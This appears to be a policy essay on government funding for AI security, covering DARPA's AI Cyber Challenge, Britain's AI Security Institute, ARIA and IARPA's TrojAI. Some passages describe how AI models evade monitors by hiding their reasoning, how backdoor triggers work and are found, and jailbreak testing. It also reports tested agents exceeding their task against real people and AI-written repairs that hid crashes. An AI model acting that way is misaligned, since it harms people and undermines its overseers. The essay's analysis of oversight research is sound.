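Britain's second challenge combined benchmark tests with a live event in January 2026, according to *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* by CREST, a British security research centre. Microsoft hosted the event, where more than 350 people worked on urgent tasks based on crime and national security. In February the government announced what it called a world-first evaluation framework, which tests detectors against problems such as fraud, impersonation and non-consensual sexual images. It said the results would set new standards for industry, but the work wasn't yet complete.

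Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the Swiss security company ImmuniWeb, doubted that the framework would bring "any systemic improvements in the near future". In The Register's *UK's 'world-first' deepfake detection framework unlikely to stop the fakes, says expert* (2026), he pointed out that many free tools and expert groups already exist, and said the bigger question is what to do after finding a fake. He is right that a better test won't make an anonymous website remove a video. But having many tools is a reason to compare them, especially when the best commercial ones get one video in five wrong.

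The tests could also put the government in a stronger position as a buyer. *UK Safety Tech Sector*, a government analysis published in 2025, counted £48 million of public contracts for online safety technology in 2024, a category much wider than deepfakes. It also warned that open-source tools and platforms' own software might reduce demand for commercial products. A free government detector could add to that pressure on small firms, whereas a test gives those with good detectors evidence to show customers.

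How much the framework helps will depend on how the government runs it. Some American suppliers said in the market study that they felt shut out of British challenges and contracts because they had to join government purchasing schemes first. Since 23 of the 59 suppliers are American, a test without them could miss the best detectors. The organisers will also need to add new fakes as generators change, and to keep some test files secret so that vendors can't train their products to pass. If only officials see how each product scored, the test may help police forces buy better detectors without helping newsrooms choose theirs.

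## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA paid for its deepfake research in advance, but it used prizes to get better tools for repairing software. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million to teams that could build AI systems to find and fix vulnerabilities in open-source programs.

These systems inspect ordinary software, so they aren't strictly AI oversight tools, but they raise the same economic problem. Hospitals, power companies and AI developers rely on many of the same free programs. All of them benefit when somebody fixes one of these programs, but each would rather somebody else paid, as the users of OpenSSL showed. The American government paid for the inspection systems and required the teams to give them away.

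### How the contest worked

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) offered prize money in stages: $1 million each to up to seven small businesses for a written proposal, $2 million to each of the seven best teams in a semifinal, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three in the final. ARPA-H, an agency that funds health research, committed $20 million to the prizes and to getting the systems into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

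Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, which ended at the DEF CON hacking conference that August, and seven advanced to the final (DARPA, 2024). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then each gave every finalist $50,000 in credits for their AI models, just over $1 million in total.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, give the fullest account of the final. They had the organisers' complete records, but they aren't neutral, because several of them built competing systems and others helped to run the contest. Each system ran for about 143 hours without human help and could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organisers planted flaws in copies of well-known open-source projects, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it.

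Most of the systems combined fuzzers with language models to find flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. A language model reads the code, predicts where it might fail and writes an input to trigger the failure. For example, a PDF reader might have a flaw that only data in a compressed part of a file can trigger. A fuzzer's random changes will usually corrupt the compressed data, so the PDF reader rejects the file before it reaches the flaw. A language model can work out the format from the code and write a short script that produces a valid file containing the data that triggers the flaw.

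An input that triggers the flaw proves the flaw exists. The system then writes a repair, rebuilds the program and tries the same input. If the input no longer triggers the flaw and the program still passes its usual tests, the system submits the repair.

The scoring favoured repairs. A proof earned up to 2 points and a repair up to 6, and both lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. Teams also lost points for mistakes. The organisers multiplied the score for each task by

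1 − (1 − r)^4

where r was the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. The Korean-American security company Theori lost about 16 points this way and finished about 9 points behind Trail of Bits, a small New York security firm. Its mistakes therefore cost it second place and $1.5 million. A company that sends maintainers a flood of bad reports usually pays no such penalty.

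According to an August 2024 message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall, any team that accepted prize money or competed in the final had to release its system under an approved open-source licence by the following year. DARPA (2025) said it wanted the systems to be able to analyse any program after the contest, whether open-source or private.

### What the systems found

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the final. At the awards ceremony in August 2025, programme manager Andrew Carney reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws. His slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, gave this as 77%. The organisers later established that only 63 flaws had been planted, and DARPA corrected its announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The number found was still 54, so the success rate rose to 86%.

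| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, first count | Final, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |

The corrected announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63 flaws. The systems repaired 80% of the 54 flaws they found.

The systems clearly improved between the two rounds, but the comparison isn't exact because the final had different tasks and gave teams more freedom in how they ran their systems. The totals also pool the work of seven systems. Team Atlanta, the winning group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, got credit for 43 proofs and 31 repairs. Someone who ran only the best system would therefore have missed some of what the seven found together.

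The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these flaws and 11 repairs, all to Java programs. CyberScoop reports that the systems repaired none of the unplanted flaws in C programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 unplanted flaws, of which the teams had repaired 12.

Many of the real flaws were minor. In Zhang and colleagues' list, 14 of the 15 flaws in Java programs made the program run out of memory or a similar resource, which usually lets an attacker crash a program but not take it over. According to Woeste in *Hack to the Future*, the security firm Ada Logics checked the findings before anyone reported them to maintainers and reproduced 27 flaws, slightly more than Zhang and colleagues counted. Some projects had already fixed their flaws, and others didn't regard the behaviour as a security problem. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example,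 warn users that a malformed document may cause any kind of error.

### What $152 paid for

DARPA announced that the systems cost an average of about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney's slides define the figure as the average cost per success, which could be a proof, a repair, a correct judgement about a bug report or a correctly linked set of these. It covers the $359,000 that the seven teams spent on computing and AI models during the final, including $82,000 on the models, but excludes the prizes, two years of development and the organisers' costs.

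DARPA's average of $152 per success seems to include many duplicates. At that price, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues counted only about 590 distinct submissions, and some of those were wrong. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it crashed. Without duplicates, each success cost more than $600.

A maintainer would care more about the cost of each repaired flaw. The systems repaired 43 planted flaws and, by DARPA's first count, 11 real ones, at a cost of about $6,600 each for computing and models. That figure is high partly because seven systems were working on the same problems, and one working alone would waste less. Adding the $29.5 million in prizes would raise it to about $550,000, which also overstates the cost of a repair because DARPA was paying for systems that people could use again.

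### Paying by prize

DARPA reduced the risk that prizes place on competitors by paying out most of the money before the final. The team Lacrosse finished last with fewer than 10 points, while the winner scored 393, but Lacrosse had already won $2 million for reaching the final. The small-business awards worked much like grants, since they went to firms whose systems hadn't yet repaired anything.

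Competitors still bore costs that don't appear in DARPA's budget. *AIxCC recap*, written by a member of one finalist team under the name lkmidas (2025), says the team largely gave up coursework and research to concentrate on the contest. Thirty-five teams were eliminated in the semifinal. If each had put in one person-year of work worth $150,000, that would add more than $5 million, and DARPA would have paid for only some of it. The work wasn't all wasted, because people learned from it, but losing teams didn't have to publish what they had built unless they had taken prize money.

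A prize also rewards performance in a single event. Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems both stopped working partway through the final. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, earned the second-highest score for proofs but very few points for repairs, because a bug kept its system from submitting them properly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Reliability matters to users too, but the final ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Because of the open-source rule, researchers can still use the good parts of a system that crashed.

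The rules also shaped the systems in less helpful ways. Teams had $135,000 to spend on each run, so they had little reason to build something a volunteer could afford. They also had little reason to use free AI models when companies were donating credits for better ones, and only one team used an open model it had trained further. As a result, although the systems themselves are free, running most of them still means paying an AI company. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests include a category with tight spending limits and another for open models.

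### Getting the systems used

As with DARPA's deepfake tools, releasing the code was not enough to make the systems usable by others. In March 2026, Chin, Kim and colleagues judged in *OSS-CRS* that all seven systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems had been built for cloud services that closed after the final, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Each team had also written its own software for tasks such as tracking spending, and it was hard to combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best repair tool from another.

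That judgement is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues' own comparison shows that three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally. Trail of Bits (2025) had a version of its system, Buttercup, that ran on a laptop. Chin and colleagues were also presenting their own solution, a common framework for running and combining the systems. They moved Team Atlanta's system into it and found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) announced that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, had adopted the framework that April. According to Georgia Tech, the winning system can now run on ordinary computers.

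DARPA and ARPA-H had also set aside $1.4 million in bonuses for finalists that used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. The agencies paid out $830,000.

The $830,000 in payments doesn't obviously fit the rules Cybersecurity Dive describes, which let each team earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project. If teams could collect only one payment per project, the payments for 30-odd projects would have totaled a little over $300,000. The total could be higher if several teams each claimed the maximum for the same project. But $830,000 is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 flaws, so the limit probably applied to each flaw.

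This money came with an incentive that the market supplies badly. DARPA reviewed the teams' plans and followed how they dealt with maintainers, so the teams had a reason to send reports that people could use. The teams still had to learn how to approach maintainers. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Jeff Diecks says that some projects found it too aggressive when a team introduced itself by submitting an AI-written repair. The teams concluded that it was more polite to explain the problem first and attach the repair for the maintainers to consider.

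The approach seems to work on a modest scale. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's project, lists 62 flaws it has found in 26 projects since the contest, and maintainers have repaired 36 of them. That is a higher share than the roughly one in eight repaired among the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, though Anthropic was sending maintainers far more reports. Some of FuzzingBrain's 62 may be among the 83 that earned bonuses.

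Operators of critical infrastructure have been much slower to take up the systems. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some didn't understand how the technology would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others wanted to use it but couldn't get permission. Axios points out that water systems, rural hospitals and local governments often lack the time, money and staff to improve their defences. Even a free tool doesn't help them much if nobody has time to run it. Many also struggle to test repairs on specialised machines.

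Operators can still benefit without using the systems themselves. Their suppliers build open-source components into equipment, so one repair to a component can eventually reach many operators. A public agency can also organise the work, as the US health department did when it worked with Trail of Bits to look for flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits says the project has fixed many of the flaws.

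### Where the teams went

The three winning teams said they would put most of their prize money into further development or look for ways to sell their systems. Theori now sells its system, Xint, to businesses and also uses it on open-source projects. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software, and its research director, Trent Brunson, said selling its system, Buttercup, would "fundamentally" change the company.

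Several members of Team Atlanta, including its leader, Taesoo Kim, joined Microsoft and helped build MDASH, which uses more than 100 specialised AI agents to find flaws and debate whether they are real. Digital Watch's *Microsoft MDASH agentic AI security system tops vulnerability discovery benchmarks* reports that MDASH helped find 16 flaws in Windows. When Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) appeared in May, only the company's engineers and a small group of customers could use MDASH.

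In Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Kim says that the contest influenced everything his team has done at the company. This is good evidence of a spillover, and Windows users gain from the repairs. But Microsoft could easily have paid for such research itself, and other defenders can't freely copy what it has built since, because the open-source rule covered only the systems that teams entered in the contest.

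### What would have happened anyway

Some of the capability already existed. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the final's tasks, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, though they made its job easier by pointing it at the parts of each program that contained flaws. The contest systems together found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and missed two that it found.

The same researchers also tried repairing the flaws with Claude Code, a general coding tool that Anthropic sells, using a model released six months before the final. Given a proof of each flaw, it repaired 33 of the 63, for about $120 in model fees across all its attempts. Claude Code and a simple repair agent from Team Atlanta's work together repaired 36. The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents repaired.

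These tests suggest that DARPA's money made the most difference on the harder flaws and in joining the steps together. Claude Code didn't have to find the flaws or decide which to work on. It also needed close supervision, because people who read the 53 repairs that passed automatic checks found that 20 were wrong. Some hid the crash without removing its cause. Team Atlanta's repairs were right 84% of the time, though by a different measure, and two other finalists' were right less than a third of the time.

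Private companies were interested in this work before the final. Google's *Hacking for Defenders* (2024) describes how the company's engineers used its existing open-source tools to build a trial system for one of the practice tasks, to help test the contest. This shows that Google had the skills and many of the tools needed for a full system, but it doesn't prove that the company would have built one by itself.

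Commercial models then improved quickly. By spring 2026 Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which soon found many more possible flaws than maintainers could handle. Better general models also leave less for a specialised system to add. Kim says a general model without specialised instructions accounts for more than half of the flaws MDASH catches, although these are relatively shallow. It seems very likely that companies would have built powerful tools for finding flaws by 2026 even if DARPA had spent nothing.

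The contest probably had more effect on when open repair systems appeared and who could study them. Suppose such systems prevent $40 million of harm a year. If companies would have given away equally good ones a year later, the contest saved society $40 million for about $30 million in prizes. If they would have done so after six months, it saved only $20 million. The prizes would be better value if companies would have kept their systems private for years, and worse value if hardly anyone used the open ones.

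The teams argue that their systems still cost less. Brunson says a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 using Claude to search a large program and find little of interest. Cybersecurity Dive calls the teams' systems far cheaper and similarly effective. This may be true of Buttercup, which breaks the work into small steps so it can use mid-priced models. But Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in the final, or roughly $2,000 per task, and Chin and colleagues warn that a system without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour. The teams also buy their models from the companies they compete with and have a commercial interest in the comparison.

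Testing both kinds of system on the same programs would settle the argument, but Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report such a test. The contest's old tasks would no longer work, since the answers may be in newer models' training data. DARPA could plant new flaws, give each system the same budget, and count the repairs that maintainers would accept.

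## Britain's AI Security Institute and its research grants

Britain has a permanent staff at its AI Security Institute, whereas DARPA paid outside teams for a contest that ended after two years. The government set up the institute in November 2023 and runs it as part of DSIT. The institute tests advanced AI models, publishes some of its findings, gives away software and funds research elsewhere.

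### Testing models and publishing results

Several leading developers let the institute test their most powerful models, and the safeguards on them, before release. The institute tested more than 30 models in the first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Before the Trends Report, it had shared its results mainly with the rest of government and with AI companies.

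A private tester could do much of this work for a fee. But few developers would pay for a public comparison that might favor a rival, and nobody else has much reason to pay for one that everyone can read. The AI Security Institute publishes such comparisons. In one, it tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital can use this gap to judge how soon criminals might get a new hacking ability from a model whose developer can't cut off their access.

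The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also compared two models released six months apart. Experts took about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got the earlier model to answer a wide range of dangerous biological questions, and more than seven hours to find one for the later model. This shows rival developers that much stronger safeguards are possible.

### Inspect

The institute's best-known free tool is Inspect, a program for testing AI models that it released in May 2024. The main parts of a test in Inspect are a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow, and a way of scoring the result.

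In a typical hacking test, a model must find a secret code on a badly protected server. Inspect starts the server inside a sandbox and gives the model the instructions. The model replies with a command, Inspect runs it and returns the output, and this continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or computing. The scorer then checks the answer. Inspect records every step, so a researcher can see whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because the server crashed. To run the same test on another company's model, the researcher changes little more than the model's name.

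Without a shared program, each testing group has to build this machinery itself. If 40 groups each spent £50,000 on it, they would spend £2 million in total on much the same thing. Their results would also be hard to compare, because a model's score can depend heavily on its instructions and number of attempts.

The best evidence of Inspect's adoption is its use by organisations that could have managed without it. METR had built its own testing platform, Vivaria, but moved to Inspect and recommended it for new projects. Google DeepMind has released some of its tests for dangerous abilities in Inspect's format. American government testers adapted AgentDojo, which measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, to run on Inspect. The institute and two non-profits also maintain a collection of more than 100 ready-made tests for Inspect. Download counts are weaker evidence, since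 automated systems often download the same program many times.

None of this shows how much safer any model became. But Inspect eases the worry, raised by OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, that testers will depend on software from a developer they test. Private firms can also build products on Inspect because its licence is open, so it is less likely to drive them out of the market than a free finished service would be.

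Inspect doesn't supply everything a tester needs, because some tests, such as a full list of questions about making weapons, would be dangerous to publish. The AI Security Institute has still kept adding to what it gives away. In June 2026 it released an engineering playbook with more of the software behind its own tests, along with RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when people ask in any of five languages.

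### Grants for alignment research

The institute also pays outside researchers. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing credits from Amazon. Its early partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic.

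More companies joined the coalition in February 2026, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's new total of £27 million. The first 60 projects, in eight countries, received grants that month.

The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, the psychologist Marcelo Mattar and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. This mix suits one of the fund's aims, to bring in people from fields such as complexity theory and cognitive science. A cryptographer who had never worked on AI probably wouldn't have started without a grant, while an established alignment researcher might have found the money elsewhere. One board member works for Google DeepMind, and several funders sell AI models, so the fund needs to ensure that projects unwelcome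 to these companies are judged fairly.

The grants are too recent to judge by their results, since basic research often takes years to produce anything useful. Counting published papers wouldn't show which ones the fund made possible. Comparing grant recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out would show more, as it would for Germany's grants for open-source software.

Other schemes are smaller. In 2024 the government announced £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects, with grants of up to £200,000. In March 2025 it launched the institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which covers threats such as criminal misuse and failures in critical systems. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* gives the same £200,000 limit, so the fund could support at least 25 projects. The separate AI Assurance Innovation Fund supports auditing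 methods.

These sums are small, but so was worldwide spending on alignment. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, guessed that it was less than $400 million a year, including about $100 million spent by government safety institutes. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about 9% of $400 million, though it is spread over more than a year, and private spending has probably grown since Fox's estimate. Fox wanted 11 countries to put 1% of their research budgets into a joint fund, which he estimated would raise world spending nearly tenfold. A shared fund would reduce free riding between countries. He also argued that even a failed effort would be useful, because governments would learn that they couldn't count on alignment research to make advanced AI safe.

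### ARIA's longer bet

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modelled loosely on DARPA, is funding more ambitious work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme set out to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job.

For example, an AI system might control part of an electricity grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of how the grid responds to changes, and a specification such as "the voltage must stay within these limits". An AI system then designs a controller and writes a proof that the controller meets the specification on that model. A simple program checks the proof and would reject a false one, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it or read its reasoning.

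The proof covers only what the engineers put in their model. If they forgot that a storm could cut two lines at once, the controller might pass the check and still cause a blackout. Writing a good model is much harder for a job like answering customers' emails, where nobody can list everything a customer might say.

The programme has changed direction. ARIA originally set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning the programme would need, but ARIA's *Funded projects* now divides the work into tools and applications. The programme now aims to have "fleets of AI agents" model and verify critical systems, and ARIA has opened new funding for cybersecurity. Several of the early theory projects have closed, though some may have finished.

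This brings Safeguarded AI closer to DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, with AI checking ordinary systems as well as being checked. The change may produce useful results sooner. The case for public funding is still stronger for the original goal, because a company would struggle to profit from a general mathematical language for describing safe behaviour.

### What the £600 million pays for

In October 2026, a few days before the Budget, the government announced a funding package but didn't publish a single total. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the package at around £600 million. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) totals the listed items at £621 million.

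| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |
| Investment in British AI companies | £60 million |
| AI research and government purchases | £60 million |
| Local AI projects | £30 million |
| Research on AI's economic effects | £23 million |
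| Chip-design academy | £18 million |
| Prize for AI that helps with public policy problems | £15 million |

The institute gets 19% of the total. Most of the rest goes to projects that use AI for other purposes or protect people against harm that AI might make worse. The Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will use AI to detect and track biological threats. That could be very valuable, and it would help if somebody misused an AI model to make a pathogen, but it wouldn't help anyone see what the model was doing.

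According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the £70 million centre will use AI to identify vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy. Project Glasswing showed that the centre will also need to help people repair them. The Cyber Shield's £25 million challenge fund for British companies could pay for repair tools.

The institute's extra £120 million covers testing and technical standards as well as oversight tools. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money has to last. The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, so £120 million spread over three years would raise its annual budget by about 60%. Reuters noted that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the previous year. The institute's extra money, about $161 million, is a little over 1% of that.

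The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a larger figure for the lab, up to £300 million, by adding company commitments to the government's £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed up to £100 million in credits, access to models and, in Anthropic's case, technical help. Such credits usually cost a company less than their face value. If supplying £1 worth of computing costs 40p, £200 million of credits would cost £80 million, and less if the computers would otherwise sit idle.

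### A warning that everyone can use

The institute's research on monitoring shows what a public body can add. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, governments, charities and universities to describe how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The institute then began tracking whether this was happening in the models it tested before release.

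In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read.

A developer that noticed its own model becoming harder to monitor might keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and a company selling monitors that read models' reasoning would have a similar motive. Each developer also knows its own models far better than its rivals'. The institute tests models from several companies, so it can tell a general trend from one company's problem. Its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and its introduction for non-specialists, *Technical primer* (2026), are both free. A bank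 choosing a monitor can now ask how well it works on a model that shows little of its reasoning, and rival developers can work on the same weakness without first discovering it themselves.

### Weaknesses of the institute

The institute has no legal power to make a company submit a model. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to develop standards with the companies and isn't trying to impose requirements. This cooperative approach may get it more information than a hostile one would. But like METR, the institute relies on access that developers can withdraw. A company could also decline to submit a model it expected to do badly.

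The government has other reasons to want good relations with the companies whose models the institute tests. In February 2025, the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the institute's new focus on security and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The Biosecurity Lab's credits now give two of the tested companies a large role in another public project. Nothing suggests that the institute has softened a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

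Testing is also getting more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the rapid release of new models and sharply rising computing costs. An agent that works on a task for days costs far more to test than a chatbot that answers one question, and testers need to repeat each task several times to get a reliable result. If costs grow by more than 60%, the institute's larger budget would buy less testing than before.

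The institute competes for staff with the companies it examines. It has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what leading AI companies pay senior researchers. Some people accept the lower salary because they believe in the work or want to influence policy. When they leave for a company, the public sector loses their work, though the company may gain someone who knows how to test models properly.

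Governments can also change what the institute is for. In February 2025, ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to emphasise national security and crime, and gave it a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. A new taskforce under the Prime Minister now drives the government's overall AI strategy, with growth and better public services among its aims, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Because the institute is part of a ministry, a future minister could redirect it again or close it without passing a law. Researchers who rely on Inspect could keep using the existing code, but somebody else would have to maintain it.

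The institute has had a serious safety failure of its own. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents it was testing had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing at the end of September. One of the changes was to monitor tests in real time, so its earlier monitoring was evidently inadequate. The institute did at least publish what had happened, and other testers can learn from its mistake.

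It is hard to say what this money has achieved. The numbers of models tested and grants awarded measure the institute's activity, not its effect. The time needed for a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, which is closer to an outcome, but developers were strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons too. Each year the institute could publish, without naming companies, how many serious weaknesses it found before release, how many the developers fixed, and how many of the fixes passed a second test.

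### American public funding

The nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had a much less stable year. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced an earlier AI safety institute in 2025. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

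In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). By October the US AI testing agency had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to a report cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

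ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the small US centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Unpublished tests can still help the government and the developers, but not a hospital or a rival company. Some of the centre's work reaches the public through partners. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it made in partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

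In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the American AI security centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Such a law could make the centre more secure than Britain's institute, but legal status alone wouldn't oblige it to publish anything.

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has left a fuller public record. Its TrojAI programme ran from 2020 and looked for trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone deliberately put into an AI model. For example, a model that monitors a network for attacks might work perfectly until a certain pattern appears in the traffic, then let the attacker in. Organisations often build on models made by strangers, and ordinary tests won't reveal a trojan unless they happen to include its trigger.

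*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways to find a trojan. Weight analysis looks for odd statistical patterns in the numbers that make up a model, and is fast but works poorly on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. For example, software can keep adjusting a small patch until adding it to any picture makes an image classifier answer "albatross". Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis but was probably the most successful approach in the programme's contests.

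People can sometimes recognise the trigger that such a search recovers. In a separate competition, 100 people saw triggers recovered by one TrojAI method and picked what each showed from eight options. 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 5% identified a texture like elephant skin, which is worse than guessing.

Much of this work failed on language models. A search can't cover every possible sentence, and a trojan's trigger could be an idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Even when investigators find a trojan, nobody can yet be sure of removing it without damaging the model.

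A later experiment looks more hopeful. Researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal signals of 40 language models to recognise when a trojan was active. The classifiers scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, that score used the best layer of the model for each trojan, and the researchers already knew the triggers and used them to train the classifiers. The result suggests a monitor could catch a known trojan in use, but finding an unknown one is much harder.

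TrojAI began when image classifiers were the main concern, and the technology changed during the program, as it did during DARPA's deepfake research. Some of its findings apply more widely. The researchers found that models can develop "natural trojans" by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Some of the program's methods can also find these faults, which developers have a commercial reason to fix.

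IARPA put TrojAI's datasets and contest results online. Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers, although people around the world did use the data. Inspect probably attracted users more easily because it saves them work on tests they already want to run, whereas using TrojAI's data meant taking up a new problem.

Reese told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, that he hoped the research would lead to a commercial antivirus for AI models, and that some of the teams might start companies. Businesses that download free models would have a clear reason to buy such a product, but they couldn't easily tell whether it worked, since most of the models they scanned would contain no trojan. NIST tested TrojAI's detectors on models that it kept hidden from the teams. It could offer companies that sell detectors the same test and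 publish the scores.

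## What public research money does to private spending

Britain's grants for alignment research are too recent to judge, but economists have spent decades studying public research money in fields such as energy, defence and medicine. They mainly ask whether this money leads private funders to spend more or less of their own.

Suppose a government grants £10 million for research on AI monitors. If the grant draws in £5 million from companies, spending on that research rises by £15 million. If private funders were already paying for similar work and withdraw £6 million, spending rises by only £4 million. The £6 million may still do some good elsewhere. A charity that no longer needs to pay for monitors might fund audits, though a company might spend the money on advertising. Few studies can track how the withdrawn money is spent.

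### Why counting successes doesn't work

Much of the best evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which 11 American government agencies give research money to small firms. Its supporters used to judge it by how many of the projects it funded succeeded. In 1991 a leading congressman praised the programme because roughly one project in four led to a new product that went on sale.

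Wallsten objects in *The R&D Boondoggle* that a success rate can't show whether the firms needed the money. Suppose officials fund the 20 most promising of 100 applicants, and ten succeed. If all ten would have found private money anyway, the programme has achieved nothing. Funding 20 doubtful projects, of which two succeeded, would have achieved more if nobody else would have paid for those two. Asking the funded firms doesn't help much, because a firm that hopes for another grant is unlikely to say it could have managed without the last one.

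Wallsten wanted agencies to choose some winners at random, as in a drug trial, but expected politics to prevent it. Economists therefore look for situations that approximate random selection. In a competition with 11 applicants and two grants, the firms ranked second and third are probably much alike, but only one gets the money. If narrow winners consistently do better than narrow losers across hundreds of competitions, the grants are probably the reason. This comparison works only if the officials who rank the firms don't know where the cutoff will be, since they could otherwise rank a favourite above it. It also provides little evidence about firms ranked far above or below the cutoff.

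### Small grants to energy firms

*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) used this method to study more than 4,500 small firms that applied for SBIR grants from two energy offices between 1995 and 2013. A first grant, worth up to $150,000 by 2013, paid for about nine months of work to show that an idea was feasible. Winners could then apply for up to $1 million more.

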